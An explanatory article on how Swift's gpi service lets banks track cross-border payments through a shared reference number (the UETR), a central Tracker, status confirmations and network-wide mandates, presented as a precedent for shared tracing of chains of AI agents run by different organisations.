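# Swift gpi end-to-end payment tracking as a precedent for tracing AI agents across organisations

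## How did a cross-border payment travel before banks shared a tracker?

Swift global payments innovation (gpi) lets banks track a cross-border payment as it passes through several banks. Swift, a cooperative owned by its member institutions, carries payment messages between more than 11,500 organisations, most of them financial. It launched gpi in 2017, combining a shared record of where each payment stands with a set of business rules that the banks agree to follow when dealing with one another. Until then, a bank could report only on its own part of a payment's journey, and a customer whose money went astray could wait weeks for an explanation.

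Chains of AI agents can leave a similar gap. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or paying, for a person or an organisation. The organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it is its operator. Suppose a manufacturer's agent orders steel from a supplier's agent, which books a lorry through a haulier's agent. Each operator can log what its own agent did and what other agents sent it. If the steel never arrives, the manufacturer cannot look up where the job stopped. It has to ask the supplier, who has to ask the haulier. These companies lack shared observability, the ability of several organisations to see the same current record of an activity that none of them wholly controls. Banks sending each other payments over Swift also lacked it until they shared a tracker.

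### Accounts and messages

Most banks hold no account with one another, so they pay each other through banks that do, an arrangement called correspondent banking. CPMI's *Correspondent banking* (2016), a report by a central banks' committee on payment systems, describes it as one bank holding deposits that other banks own and making payments for them.

AIER, an American economics institute, gives the example of a grocer in Philadelphia who owes a mustard supplier in Cologne €100,000. The grocer's local bank cannot make euro payments itself, so it takes $117,000 from the grocer's account and sends an instruction to Bank of America, a large bank where it keeps an account. Bank of America takes $117,000 from the local bank's account. It then instructs a large German bank, where it keeps a euro account, to pay the supplier €100,000 from that account. If the supplier uses a different bank, the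 German bank passes the payment on through another account or through a payment system to which both banks belong.

Each bank lowers one balance and raises another in its own books, so no money crosses the Atlantic. The payment is complete when the last bank raises the supplier's balance. The grocer's bank is called the originating bank, the supplier's bank is the beneficiary bank, and the banks between them are intermediary banks. The whole sequence is called a correspondent chain.

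The bank in Philadelphia doesn't simply open an account in Cologne, partly because banks must vet every bank they deal with. Wim Raymaekers, who ran Swift's banking business, told American Banker in *Is this Swift's answer to Ripple?* that compliance departments forbid payments between banks that lack the required information about each other, whatever technology they use. Chains grow longer where fewer people trade the two currencies, according to the Bank of England's *Cross-border payments*. Most chains are short, though. *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments* (Nilsson, Bouther and colleagues, 2022) examined about 20 million payments from the autumn of 2020 and found just over one intermediary on average, and three or more in less than one per cent of cases. Even with only one intermediary, the first and last banks have no account relationship with each other.

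Swift transmits the payment instruction. It holds no funds and manages no accounts for customers, according to its *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025). The banks settle the payment, meaning they transfer the actual value, by changing the balances they keep with one another or by using a payment system such as Fedwire in the United States. An instruction can therefore arrive within seconds, but the supplier can still be unpaid days later.

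Banks usually sent the instruction for a customer's payment as an MT 103 message. Its replacement, pacs.008, is part of ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages with richer and more strictly structured data. Swift ran the old and new formats side by side from March 2023 until 22 November 2025, and since that day banks have had to use ISO 20022 for payment instructions. Two days after the changeover, 97% of instructions complied, and Swift set up a temporary service to convert the rest. Swift's early gpi documents all refer to MT messages.

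The instruction can take one of two routes. In the serial method, the MT 103 goes from bank to bank along the chain and the settlement goes with it, one pair of accounts at a time. In the cover method, the originating bank sends the MT 103 straight to the beneficiary bank and sends a separate message, the MT 202 COV, through the intermediaries to move the money. (Its ISO 20022 successor is pacs.009 COV, as the conversion table in Swift's *ISO 20022 end of coexistence* (2025) shows.)

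### What each bank could see

Each bank could vouch for what Swift's *Delivering the future of cross-border payments, today* calls "its own leg of the payment". It knew who had instructed it, what it had done with its own accounts, and whom it had instructed next.

What the beneficiary bank knew about an incoming payment depended on the route. With a serial payment, the CPMI noted, the bank does not learn that money is on its way until every intermediary has processed the message. With a cover payment it knows at once and can investigate if the funds fail to appear, but it has to match two separate flows and may feel pressed to credit a big customer before the money arrives. Until 2009 the message for cover payments had no room for details of the customers at either end, so an intermediary bank might not realise that it was handling a customer's payment. Swift and the banks introduced the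 MT 202 COV to include those details, mainly so that banks could screen payments for money laundering and sanctions.

Fees were harder to fix. Under the serial method, each intermediary typically deducts its charge, which bankers call a lifting fee, from the payment itself. The mustard supplier therefore receives less than €100,000, and the grocer's invoice remains partly unpaid. The Clearing House (2019), a US payments company, and three bankers' associations explained that the originating bank often cannot say in advance how much will be deducted. It can agree a price with its own correspondent, the first link in the chain, but frequently doesn't know the route or the charges after that.

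The originating bank could put the code OUR in the instruction, which asks the banks down the chain to bill it for their fees instead of deducting them from the payment. But OUR is a market custom with no legal force, and the further the instruction travels, the more likely it is that some bank ignores, changes or drops the code. The associations knew of only two cases in which the originating bank could be sure of the fees. In the first, its own correspondent was the beneficiary bank. In the second, it sent a cover payment to a beneficiary bank that honoured OUR and with which it already had permission to exchange Swift messages. Vetting a foreign bank for that permission could take as long as two years.

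These associations were lobbying to keep a temporary exception to a US law that required banks to give consumers exact figures for transfers abroad. The exception let banks give estimates instead. But the associations' description of how payments travelled is credible, because the regulator had given much the same one years earlier. In *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* (2013), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) observed that no single provider controls such a network or has relationships with everyone in it, that any bank along the way may deduct a fee or set the exchange rate, and that there had been no uniform way for those banks to tell the originating bank what they would charge. It is less clear how often this mattered. According to figures that The Clearing House took from the bureau's own review, banks used the exception for 6.4% of their consumer transfers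 in 2017. Eight of the ten largest US banks used it, and the figure excludes payments between businesses.

Delays stayed hidden because nobody had to report them. Banks received instructions quickly but delayed acting on them. AIER blamed time zones, mistakes in the instructions, and banks waiting to bundle several customers' payments along the same route to save money. Pedro Mullor, one of gpi's founders at Swift, wrote in *How the gpi came to be* (2018) that delays of several days were not uncommon and that the sender heard nothing about them. He quotes a banker who compared the experience to "throwing the money over the wall and hoping for the best". In his view, the cause was a lack of coordination between banks, whose back offices did not pass this information on to each other, rather than Swift's network.

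### Looking for a missing payment

Suppose the supplier in Cologne is still waiting for the grocer's payment after a week. Swift has described how an enquiry about a late payment used to work, and this payment can serve as an example.

The supplier asks its bank about the payment. That bank has received no instruction, so it asks the grocer's bank whether there was a payment at all. The grocer's bank can show that it debited the grocer and instructed Bank of America, but it has no record of what happened next. It sends an enquiry to Bank of America, where someone searches the records and finds that the instruction went on to the large German bank the same day. Bank of America asks the German bank, where an employee finds the payment held up by, say, a mistake in the account details. The enquiry has by then crossed the Atlantic twice, although the money was in Germany all along. The answer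 goes back through Bank of America and the grocer's bank in Philadelphia to the supplier's bank, which tells the supplier.

Banks did all this by email and telephone, with frequent back and forth, and according to Swift it could take days or even weeks. A bank that wanted its money back had to call the banks downstream one after another, American Banker reported.

Swift had a solution to sell when it wrote this, and it conceded that only a very small share of payments needed investigating, though it gave no number. But a banker who had just become a customer of Ripple, a start-up that wanted to replace Swift, made the same complaint to an American Banker reporter in early 2019. He had sent a payment abroad on 29 December, and on 4 January he did not know where it was. By then gpi had been running for about two years, so its launch had not ended such cases everywhere.

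### Why the banks acted, and what they promised

Banks had long put up with this because their customers had few alternatives. Correspondent banks also competed with each other, so they had little reason to cooperate beyond deals between pairs of banks. By 2015 new rivals were emerging. Ripple proposed to send the message and the value together on a shared ledger, and some 30 banks had joined R3, a consortium working on similar technology. When Swift announced gpi that December, Finextra's *Swift bids to save correspondent banks from extinction* described Swift as "stung into action" by these rivals. Mullor, an insider, also says that the team hurried because of the start-ups, and that it therefore kept the existing payment system and left newer technologies for later. The threat seems to have mattered more than the product, since AIER noted in mid-2018 that Ripple's payment platform was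 not yet in use, when a quarter of Swift's cross-border payment traffic already went through gpi.

Customers had also begun to compare banks with parcel services. *International payments* (Barbey, Dab and colleagues, 2017), a paper by the consultancy BCG and Swift, noted that shoppers could follow an Amazon delivery in real time but lost sight of their bank transfers for a day or two. It cited a survey in which poor delivery was the most common reason company treasurers changed banks, with price second. TransferWise, a money transfer company, began marketing to small businesses in 2016, claiming to charge a seventh of what banks did. The banks' own costs were rising too. They had to pay for compliance and keep money in accounts abroad so that payments could go through. The paper put the cost of holding that money at 35% of the cost of an international payment. Banks can hold less of it if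 they can see which payments are coming in.

The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT's global payments innovation initiative*, from autumn 2016, lists what companies were asking for: payments that arrive at the time set in the contract, clarity about deductions, and confirmation that the supplier has the money. The confirmation nearly covered only the payment's arrival at the beneficiary bank. Mullor recalls the programme manager asking whether a company would value knowing that. Mullor said no, a company wants to know that the bank has credited the supplier's account. The rest of the design was developed around that answer in three workshops with 15 large banks between October 2015 and January 2016.

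Swift's first announcement of gpi, *Delivering a new standard in cross-border payments* (2015), promised same-day use of funds, "transparency and predictability of fees", end-to-end tracking, and the transfer of "rich payment information". The service overview that Swift (2018) gave to banks after the launch worded these promises a little differently. Same-day use now meant the same day in the time zone of the receiving gpi bank. The fee promise no longer included "predictability". It required banks to disclose what they deducted, which is less than telling the payer beforehand what the payment will cost, and US banks were still saying in 2019 that they often could not do that. The "rich" information became remittance information, typically an invoice number, which banks pass on unaltered so that the recipient can tell what the money is for.

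The wording of the tracking promise did not change. To keep that promise, Swift had to create the UETR, a reference number that stays the same from the first bank to the last, and the Tracker, a database to which the banks report what they have done with the payment.

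## How does one reference number let every bank see the same payment?

Banks numbered their payments before gpi, but each bank used its own numbers. The sending bank wrote a reference of up to 16 characters in the MT 103, and the next bank replaced it with its own when it sent the payment on. Anyone looking for a missing payment had to match each bank's reference to the next bank's. To ask the German bank about the grocer's payment, Bank of America would have had to look up the reference it had put on its own outgoing message.

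Payers could also add a reference, such as an order number, for the banks to pass along. These references did not reliably identify a payment, because two payers could choose the same number and others might give none. The new message format has a compulsory field for the payer's reference, but a bank may enter "NOTPROVIDED" if its customer gave none, according to Swift's guide to the format, the *CBPR+ User Handbook* (2022).

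With the UETR, all the banks in the chain use one code for the payment, and nobody has to translate.

### Thirty-six characters

Swift's *g4c* (2019), a presentation for company treasurers, shows a sample UETR: a1700db1-90b2-4948-83d8-6309c5c34a3d. It has 32 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) and four hyphens. Programmers call this kind of code a UUID, or universally unique identifier, and use it to label things such as files and database entries.

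The UETR is a version 4 UUID. *RFC 9562*, the internet standard for UUIDs by Davis, Peabody and Leach, describes how software builds one. Each hexadecimal digit stands for four bits, which makes 128 bits in all. Six of these are fixed. The third group of digits always starts with 4, which fixes four bits, and the fourth group always starts with 8, 9, a or b, which fixes two. The software picks the other 122 at random.

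A UETR doesn't show which bank created it, when, or how much the payment was for, so it is useless without a record to look it up in. Version 1 codes, by contrast, contain the time of their creation and can contain the network address of the machine that made them, which Davis and colleagues list as a privacy problem.

Banks generate the codes themselves, so a bank in Lima and a bank in Oslo can each create one in the same second without asking Swift or each other. They rely on chance to keep the codes different, and the odds of a duplicate are easy to calculate.

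There are 2^122 possible codes, or about 5.3 × 10^36, so any two payments get the same one with a probability of 1/2^122. Among n payments there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to n²/2 when n is large, and any of those pairs could match. Multiplying the number of pairs by the chance for each pair gives the approximate chance of at least one match:

n² / (2 · 2^122)

This slightly overstates the chance because it counts a case with several matches more than once, but the error is negligible when the result is tiny. For ten billion payments, n² is 10^20 and the denominator is about 1.06 × 10^37, so the chance that any two share a code is about 1 in 10^17. Banks would have to send about 100 trillion payments before the chance reached one in a billion.

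The calculation assumes that every bank's software picks the bits at random. A faulty random number generator, or a program that reuses an old code, could produce duplicates much sooner. A central issuer could prevent some of these duplicates, but every bank would then have to contact it before sending a payment. Without one, a single machine can produce ten million codes a second, according to Davis and colleagues.

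### Who creates the code, and who copies it

The originating bank usually creates the UETR, but the paying company can create it instead and include it in its instruction to the bank. Companies asked for this option when Swift consulted them in 2018, because it saved them from matching the bank's code to their own records later. If neither supplies a code, the software that connects the bank to Swift can add one. The network rejects a payment message without a UETR and returns it to the sender, according to Swift's *What are UETRs and are you ready to process them?* (2018).

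An intermediary bank that receives a unique end-to-end transaction reference (UETR) must pass it on unchanged in its next message, and in all other cases the sender must use a new one, according to Swift's *MT Standards Release 2018 is bigger and has more impact than most*. Since November 2018 this rule has applied to every bank that sends the payments it covers over Swift, whether or not the bank belongs to gpi.

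Connecting software that adds missing codes could also make one payment look like two. If an intermediary's payment system receives a UETR but fails to copy it, the software might add a new one. The Tracker would then show one payment that stopped at the intermediary and another that began there. The pass-on rule forbids this, but a format check would not catch it because the new code would also be valid. The banks therefore had to adapt their own payment systems, and Swift told them to do so even if their connecting software could generate codes.

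In the old message format, the UETR that identifies a payment sits in field 121, in a header separate from the payment text. Members of gpi also fill in field 111 to show which service rules they are using, and the value 001 marks a gpi customer payment. Banks outside gpi must send field 121 but may not send or forward field 111.

In the new format's pacs.008 message, the payment's identifiers must include the UETR. A separate service code, G001, serves the same purpose as field 111.

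### How the Tracker learns where a payment is

With gpi, the instruction still goes from bank to bank, but Swift also collects information about the payment in the Tracker under a single reference number, the UETR.

The Tracker gets some of that information from the payment messages. When a bank forwards a payment over Swift, the Tracker takes the new status from the outgoing message, so the bank doesn't have to report it. Oracle's manual for its bank payment software, *SWIFT gpi*, says the software sends no report in these cases because the Tracker generates one.

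But a bank can credit a customer, or hold a payment for checks, without sending another payment message, and Swift would not know. Swift therefore requires the bank to send the Tracker a confirmation for every incoming customer payment that does not immediately lead to another payment message on its network. In the confirmation, the bank reports whether it has credited the beneficiary, rejected the payment, passed it to a bank outside the network or put it on hold.

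Banks have three routes for these reports:

- **A message over Swift.** The bank addresses it to the Tracker much as it would address a message to another bank. In the old format this is an MT 199. The ISO 20022 equivalent is called trck.001.
- **A programming interface, or API.** The bank's software updates the Tracker directly, using the UETR to pick out the payment.
- **A manual screen.** An employee finds the payment and enters the outcome by hand, which is practical only for a bank with few payments.

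A bank can also export a file listing what happened to its payments that day. Its connecting software turns each line into a separate update and sends it as a message or through the API. Swift's *Unlocking payment confirmations for all* recommends this to avoid new development work, since most payment systems can already export a file. But a bank that exports its file only in the evening will report a morning credit hours late.

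Reports can also go missing because of the change in message format. Swift's *Universal confirmations* advises banks that have moved to pacs.008 to check that they can confirm such payments as well as send them. It says automatic reports might be blocked because, for example, a bank left these confirmations out of its migration plans. It also recommends that banks stop using the MT 199 for reports, because Swift planned no new functions for that route after November 2025.

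Once a confirmation is in the Tracker, Swift makes it available to the gpi banks earlier in the chain. They can receive it as a message, fetch it through the API or look it up on the screen. Oracle's software uses the UETR to match an incoming report to the payment the bank sent, and displays them together. An employee at the originating bank can see the latest status without knowing any other bank's reference numbers.

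### What the status codes mean

Every confirmation has a four-letter status. If the payment is still under way, the status is ACSP, for settlement in progress, and a second code gives the reason. The Oracle manual lists these combinations for customer payments:

| Code | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| ACCC | The beneficiary's account has been credited | The beneficiary bank, after it books the credit |
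| RJCT | Rejected | The bank that rejects or cancels the payment |
| ACSP/G000 | In progress, passed to a gpi bank | The Tracker, from the forwarded message |
| ACSP/G001 | In progress, passed to a bank outside gpi | The Tracker, from the forwarded message |
| ACSP/G002 | In progress, credit may not be confirmed the same day | The bank holding the payment |
| ACSP/G003 | Awaiting documents or other information | The bank holding the payment |
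| ACSP/G004 | Awaiting funds | The bank holding the payment |

(G001 has two unrelated meanings. In a confirmation it means that the payment has gone to a non-member, while in a pacs.008 it marks a payment sent under the gpi service.)

A rejection can include a reason code, such as AC01 for a wrong account number or AC04 for a closed account, but the code is not always informative. When Oracle's software automatically cancels a payment and finds no reason code to match the error, it sends MS03, which means the bank has not specified a reason. It also reports a payment as rejected (RJCT) when a bank seizes it under sanctions. The originating bank would normally expect to get a rejected payment back, but a seized one stays where it is. In such cases, someone may still have to contact the other bank, though the Tracker shows which one.

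### Following $100,000 through four banks

An importer at Bank A owes $100,000 to a supplier at Bank D, and the payment passes through Banks B and C. All four banks belong to gpi. The importer has asked for shared charges, so the intermediaries may deduct their fees from the payment. B takes $20 and C takes $15. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows an example in Swift's handbook, where two intermediaries take $10 and $5 from a $100 payment.

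The banks use the serial method. B takes $100,000 from A's account and adds $99,980 to C's account. C then adds $99,965 to D's account, and D pays the supplier. Suppose that D needs a copy of the invoice before it can pay the supplier.

| Step | Payment message | Status report | What Bank A sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A debits the importer and instructs B | pacs.008 from A to B for $100,000, with a new UETR | The Tracker generates ACSP/G000 | In progress, with B |
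| 2. B takes its fee and instructs C | pacs.008 from B to C for $99,980, with the same UETR and B's fee of $20 | The Tracker generates ACSP/G000 | In progress, with C; $20 deducted |
| 3. C takes its fee and instructs D | pacs.008 from C to D for $99,965, with the same UETR and both fees | The Tracker generates ACSP/G000 | In progress, with D; $20 and $15 deducted |
| 4. D waits for the invoice | None | D reports ACSP/G003 by the end of its day | With D, awaiting documents |
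| 5. D credits the supplier the next morning | None | D reports ACCC | Credited, $99,965, with the date and time |

The amount in the message changes at each step because it is the sum one bank is transferring to the next. A separate field preserves the original $100,000. Banks add their fees to a list in the order they handled the payment, and Oracle's software enters a zero if the bank using it charged nothing. If the supplier complains about the missing $35, Bank A can use the Tracker to explain it.

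For the first three reports, the banks only had to send the payment correctly. Without the last two, Bank A would know only that D had received the instruction, not whether the supplier had been paid or the money was still on hold for an invoice.

Step 4 also shows how the Tracker can lag behind events. If D puts the payment aside at ten in the morning, Swift gives it until the end of its day to report that the payment is pending. Oracle's software produces these interim reports with a job that runs once a day. Until D reports, Bank A sees only that the payment is in progress with D. Swift often describes the tracking as real-time, which is fair for a payment moving between banks over its network but less so for one waiting inside a bank.

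Even so, the delay is much shorter than in the old kind of enquiry. By the end of D's day, Bank A can see that the supplier needs to send an invoice and can tell the importer to let the supplier know.

### When one of the banks is outside gpi

Now suppose Bank C has not joined gpi. B sends it the same payment of $99,980, and this time the Tracker generates ACSP/G001 to show that the payment has gone to a non-member. C takes its $15 and sends $99,965 to D.

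Bank C is not a gpi member, but it still has to copy the UETR, so Swift can recognise the message from C to D as part of the same payment. Bank A can then see that the money has moved on to D. In gpi's first design, tracking stopped with the messages sent by the last gpi bank, so A would have seen only that B had passed the payment to C. Swift extended tracking to messages sent by non-members in November 2018, when it made the UETR compulsory for everyone.

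Bank A loses information about the fees, however, because a non-member doesn't have to include what it deducted in its confirmations. Swift warns gpi banks to expect reports with less data. In this example, A could still work out C's fee. It knows that B took $20 and the supplier received $99,965, so C must have taken the other $15. With two non-members in the chain, A might know the total they deducted but not how much each took.

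C also hasn't promised the other banks that it will pass the payment on the same day. A gpi bank holding the payment would have to report this by the evening, but C meets Swift's general requirement if it reports within two business days of the date the payment was due to settle. Until C reports, A can see that C has the payment but not what C is doing with it.

A non-member such as C can also affect the service that a gpi member further along the chain provides. In the old format, C could not forward field 111, so D, a gpi member, received the payment with a UETR but without the gpi mark. Oracle's software checks such a payment against the bank's ordinary cut-off time, the hour after which the bank stops processing payments for that day, instead of the gpi cut-off time. It still reports the credit to the Tracker.

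If D were the non-member instead, A would still have the full list of fees up to D but would depend on D for the final report. For transfers that banks make on their own account, Swift planned a separate code, ACSP/G006, to show that the payment had reached a beneficiary bank outside gpi. The code would have confirmed to the sender that the message had arrived, but not that the money had been credited.

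The payment is more likely to disappear from view altogether if C sends it on outside Swift, for example through a domestic payment system, because there may be no further Swift message to give the Tracker a status. C can report that it has passed the payment to a bank outside the network, but Swift's guidance is inconsistent about whether it must. The instructions for gpi members require this report, while Swift's *What is a Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR)?* only recommends it. By mid-2018 Swift had arranged for several major clearing systems, including those for dollars and euros, to handle gpi payments, so a payment that leaves Swift's network can sometimes still be tracked.

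### One code for the instruction and the money

If the same four banks use the cover method instead, A sends D a pacs.008 for $100,000 and sends B the covering payment, a pacs.009 COV. B passes this on to C, which adds the $100,000 to the account it holds for D.

Bank D now has an instruction from A and money from C, and it has to match them. The names in the two messages don't help much, because the parties change roles. Citi's guide *ISO 20022* compares the two messages. In the pacs.008, the importer is the debtor and A is the debtor's bank. In the covering payment, A is the debtor, and the importer appears separately as the underlying debtor. If A has sent D several payments of the same size that day, the amount isn't enough to match them either.

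For this reason, A must also put the UETR of the customer's payment in the covering payment, and B must copy it when it forwards the cover to C. Oracle's *STP Queue Processing* describes how a beneficiary bank can use the UETR. The software keeps the pacs.008 in a queue. When a covering payment arrives and passes the sanctions check, the software compares the UETRs in the two messages, and compares A's own reference for the pacs.008 with the reference in the cover. If both match, it releases the customer's payment for processing.

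The shared code also lets D trace a cover that has not arrived. Before, D could see only that the cover was missing. Now it can follow the cover in the Tracker and find, say, that B has not yet sent it on. If the cover is still missing at the end of the day, D reports ACSP/G004, and A can see that D is waiting for funds. Once C has credited D's account, C reports this to the Tracker, which notifies D. Under Swift's 2018 service description for gpi banks, D should then credit the supplier immediately. Banks could also sign up for a report on covers that appeared to be missing.

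Intermediary banks are not supposed to deduct fees from a covering payment. Some had done so because they regarded it as an ordinary commercial payment, so the beneficiary bank received less than the instructed amount. In the new format, a pacs.009 has no field for shared charges or an original amount because, according to the handbook, the full sum should reach the beneficiary bank.

A can add the code WFSM to the pacs.008 to tell D to wait until the cover has settled before processing the instruction and crediting the supplier.

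Some chains combine the two methods. In one example from the handbook, Bank A sends the payment to Bank B serially. B has a direct relationship with the beneficiary bank, so it sends the instruction there and routes the money separately through two other banks. This takes two messages, and B copies A's UETR into both.

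## How did Swift get thousands of banks to take part?

A bank can follow a payment down the chain only if the other banks pass on its reference (the UETR) and report what they did with the money. Swift therefore needed thousands of banks to change their systems, including many that would gain little from it. It began with volunteers in January 2017 and never made gpi membership compulsory, but it later extended two of the members' duties to banks outside gpi. From November 2018 those banks had to carry the UETR, and from November 2020 they also had to report what happened to each incoming customer payment.

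### Large banks first

The first live gpi message went out in January 2017, according to Finextra's *Sibos 2019*, an interview with Fabien Depasse of Swift. By March 2018 more than 150 banks had signed up, according to Swift (2018). They accounted for less than 2% of Swift's 11,000 customers but over 78% of its cross-border payment traffic.

Because a small number of banks handled much of the traffic, Swift could offer its volunteers a useful service before most banks had joined. The average payment chain has only about one intermediary, so a payment between two large banks could often go entirely through members.

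These banks also competed for the same corporate customers, and company treasurers were already switching banks over poor delivery. Lars Sjögren, who ran transaction banking at Danske Bank, said that until 2017 banks had found it impossible to gather tracking information for their customers. Once one bank could show a treasurer where a payment was, its rivals had a reason to offer the same.

Banks could join gpi without sending all their payments through it. In March 2018 the service carried only about 10% of Swift's cross-border payments. A shortage of members to pay can't explain most of the gap between membership and use. If members accounted for 78% of the traffic at both the sending and the receiving end, and banks paid each other at random, about 61% of payments would go from one member to another (0.78 × 0.78). Many members had probably not started using gpi yet, or were using it for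 only part of their business. Swift's later guidance to members shows that a bank could register one branch and leave out others, or leave out certain country routes. Use was already higher on some routes, and gpi carried more than a quarter of payments between the United States and China.

gpi grew quickly after that. The figures below come from Swift's March 2018 announcement, AIER (for mid-2018), Swift's *How payment market infrastructures can support gpi payments* (for October 2018), Finextra, and Swift's *Annual Review 2020*.

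| Date | Signed up to gpi | Share of Swift's cross-border payments sent through gpi |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 150+ banks | 10% |
| Mid-2018 | – | about 25% |
| October 2018 | 270+ institutions | – |
| 2019 | 3,500+ institutions | nearly 60% |
| End of 2020 | 4,200+ institutions | over 75% |

Membership rose from 270 to 3,500 in about a year, perhaps partly because Swift changed how it counted members. The 4,200 institutions taking part in 2020 belonged to some 790 banking groups, including all of the 60 largest. If Swift counted groups in 2018 and every subsidiary in 2019, far fewer banks made a new decision to join than the table suggests. The share of payments better shows how much banks used the service.

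### A reference that no bank could leave out

Banks that volunteered could not give each other a complete view, because a payment might pass through a bank that had not joined. Swift closed much of this gap with its yearly standards release. Every November it updates its message formats, and its users have to adapt their software. In 2018 it included the UETR as one more field among the changes its 11,000 customers had to make anyway, so it didn't have to convince them that tracking was worth the trouble.

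Swift held information sessions for banks that February, announced the plan publicly in March, and made the UETR field compulsory on 18 November. From then on, the network returned any payment message that left it out.

Banks could mostly automate compliance. Once an intermediary had adapted its system to copy the code, its staff had nothing further to decide, and the network checked each message automatically.

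Swift also hoped the rule would attract more banks to gpi. Navinder Duggal of DBS, a Singaporean bank that had joined early, predicted that tracking payments through non-members would "drive more banks to join the service". Members got a fuller view of payments without any extra work. Non-members had to adapt their systems and could not yet look up payments, but Swift told them they had taken a big step towards using the service.

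In November 2019 Swift introduced a free Basic Tracker for all banks, according to a study Swift commissioned from the consultancy Aite Group. It let banks outside gpi do simple searches and enter confirmations by hand. They still had to pay for gpi to see the fees other banks had deducted, or to add tracking to their customers' online banking. Swift advertised an easy upgrade from the Basic Tracker to gpi.

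### Domestic payment systems

Swift can require a field only in the messages it carries. Once a payment reaches the recipient's country, it often continues through a domestic payment system, and some of these run on other networks with their own message formats. If the local format has no agreed place for the UETR, end-to-end tracking stops, and the banks handle the rest of the transfer as an ordinary payment, without the gpi commitments on speed and fees.

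How much work this took depended on how the domestic system used Swift. Systems that use a Swift service to copy payment messages to their operator could already handle gpi payments. Other systems receive a Swift message from one bank and send a new one to the next. From November 2018 they had to pass on the UETR, but they could choose whether to relay the code that marks a payment as gpi.

Swift could not impose anything on payment systems that used other networks, so the operators of those systems had to agree with the local banks on where to put the two codes. Swift recommended that they compare the formats, choose a field, publish the choice and set a date for testing. The operators had to deliver what the sending bank had written, but they didn't have to check the codes or find out whether the banks belonged to gpi.

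By October 2018 more than 55 payment systems were exchanging gpi payments. CIPS, which handles cross-border payments in China's currency, had published its arrangements in January 2017, the month gpi went live. In Japan, the bankers' association recommended a way to include the codes, starting in November 2018, and let each bank decide whether to use it. The manager of Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's payment system, presented the change as a service to participants that were also gpi members. Large banks were thus both customers of the domestic system and gpi members that wanted tracking to continue over it.

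Non-members had to pass on the UETR when they sent a payment over Swift, but Swift's guidance did not require them to do so over these domestic systems.

### Reporting what happened to the money

The reference alone could not show a company that its supplier had the money, so Swift also needed confirmations from the banks. Depasse compared a confirmation to the two blue ticks in WhatsApp, which show the sender that someone has read a message. Swift's *Universal payment confirmations* explains that without a confirmation, a seller may hold back the goods.

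Confirming a payment takes more work than copying a code. A bank has to connect the Tracker to the system it uses to credit accounts, or have staff enter each result, and it has to report stuck payments as well as completed ones. The beneficiary bank does this work, while much of the benefit goes to the originating bank and its customer. A bank that mostly receives payments, perhaps in a country where many families live on money from relatives abroad, therefore benefits much less from other banks' confirmations than a bank that sends as many payments as it receives.

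Even gpi members, which had promised each other confirmations, often failed to send them. In the second quarter of 2020, more than three years after the launch, banks confirmed only 56% of gpi payments by value, according to Swift.

On 22 November 2020 Swift made confirmations compulsory, again through its yearly release. The rule applies to supervised financial institutions and participants in payment systems that receive customer payments over Swift. Swift's *Frequently asked questions about Universal Confirmations* says that gpi members must confirm for all their branches and country routes, including those they had not signed up to gpi.

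Swift could not enforce this rule by rejecting messages, as it did for missing UETRs, because a bank that forgets a confirmation sends no message to reject. But Swift knows which payments each bank has received, so it can count how many of them the bank has reported on.

Swift's *Universal Confirmations measurement rules* requires banks to report on at least 80% of the payments they receive in a week, each within two business days. A bank that receives 1,000 payments can therefore leave 200 unreported and still pass. Reports that a payment is on hold or has left Swift's network also count, so the bank may confirm fewer than 800 payments as credited. The threshold for gpi members is 90%.

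Banks that pass get a green rating. If a bank falls short for one week, its rating turns orange, and it has 12 weeks to improve before the rating turns red. Swift started the official measurement on 5 September 2020, so most of the 12 weeks had passed when the duty took effect. Swift warned that any bank still failing two weeks after 22 November would get a red rating.

At first a bank could see only its own result. Since 1 June 2021 other Swift users have been able to see it too, through the Basic Tracker or, for gpi members, the Observer, Swift's scorecard. A bank that relies on the Basic Tracker and whose result is red also can't search for payments it has sent until its result is green again. It keeps the rest of its access so that it can still enter the confirmations it is required to give.

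This penalty is roughly fair, since a bank that doesn't report on other banks' payments can no longer look up its own. But it has little effect on banks that send few payments, which also have the least reason to confirm. These banks may care more that other banks can see a red rating.

Swift reported that banks had confirmed over 90% of cross-border transactions on the busiest routes by the end of 2020, about six weeks after the deadline and months before banks could see each other's ratings. The figure excludes quieter routes, where small banks that confirm by hand may handle more of the payments.

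Banks' performance can also get worse. In its current guidance, Swift tells banks that have moved to the new message format to look for branches rated orange or red, and to check whether staff who confirm payments by hand have been trained to handle the new messages.

### Did the mandates do the work?

Banks' commercial interest explains much of gpi's growth. Its share of payments rose from 10% to about a quarter between March and mid-2018, before the UETR rule took effect. Even after that, banks did not have to join gpi, but by the end of 2020 they were sending three quarters of Swift's cross-border payments through it.

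Banks were under some pressure to join, however. When Swift announced the UETR rule in March 2018, it also said that gpi would be the standard for all cross-border payments on its network by the end of 2020, so a bank planning its budget could expect to have to adopt it. The mandates also reduced the work of joining, because a bank that had already adapted its systems to copy the reference, and later to confirm payments, had met part of the requirements for membership. The adoption figures don't show how much these effects contributed compared with demand.

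The case for the mandates is stronger for the two duties themselves. Commercial demand had brought in about 150 banks by March 2018, but it seems unlikely to have led thousands of small institutions to carry a reference mainly for other banks' benefit. From November 2018, all of them had to carry it.

Confirmations are a closer test, because members had promised them from the start and corporate customers had asked for them before gpi existed. After three years, banks still left 44% of gpi payments, by value, unconfirmed. Within about six months, as Swift began measuring banks and the duty to confirm took effect, confirmations on the busiest routes passed 90%. The first figure is a share of the money sent through gpi and the second is a share of transactions on selected routes, so the true improvement could be smaller than 34 percentage points. Still, customers' wishes had not changed much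 in those months, so the rule is the most likely reason for the rise.

Waiting to make the UETR compulsory probably also helped. If Swift had done so in 2017, it would have been asking 11,000 institutions to rebuild their systems for a service no one had used. By 2018 it could point to a working Tracker and to members that handled most of the traffic.

### Volunteers again in 2026

Swift has since gone back to volunteers for a more demanding set of promises. In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced a framework for payments by consumers and small businesses, which it was developing with more than 30 banks from 17 countries. Swift's *Transforming the experience for retail cross-border payments* (2025) lists what participating banks commit to:

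- telling customers the fees and the exchange rate before they pay
- delivering the full amount, with no deductions on the way
- letting customers follow the payment from end to end
- settling instantly where the destination's payment system allows it

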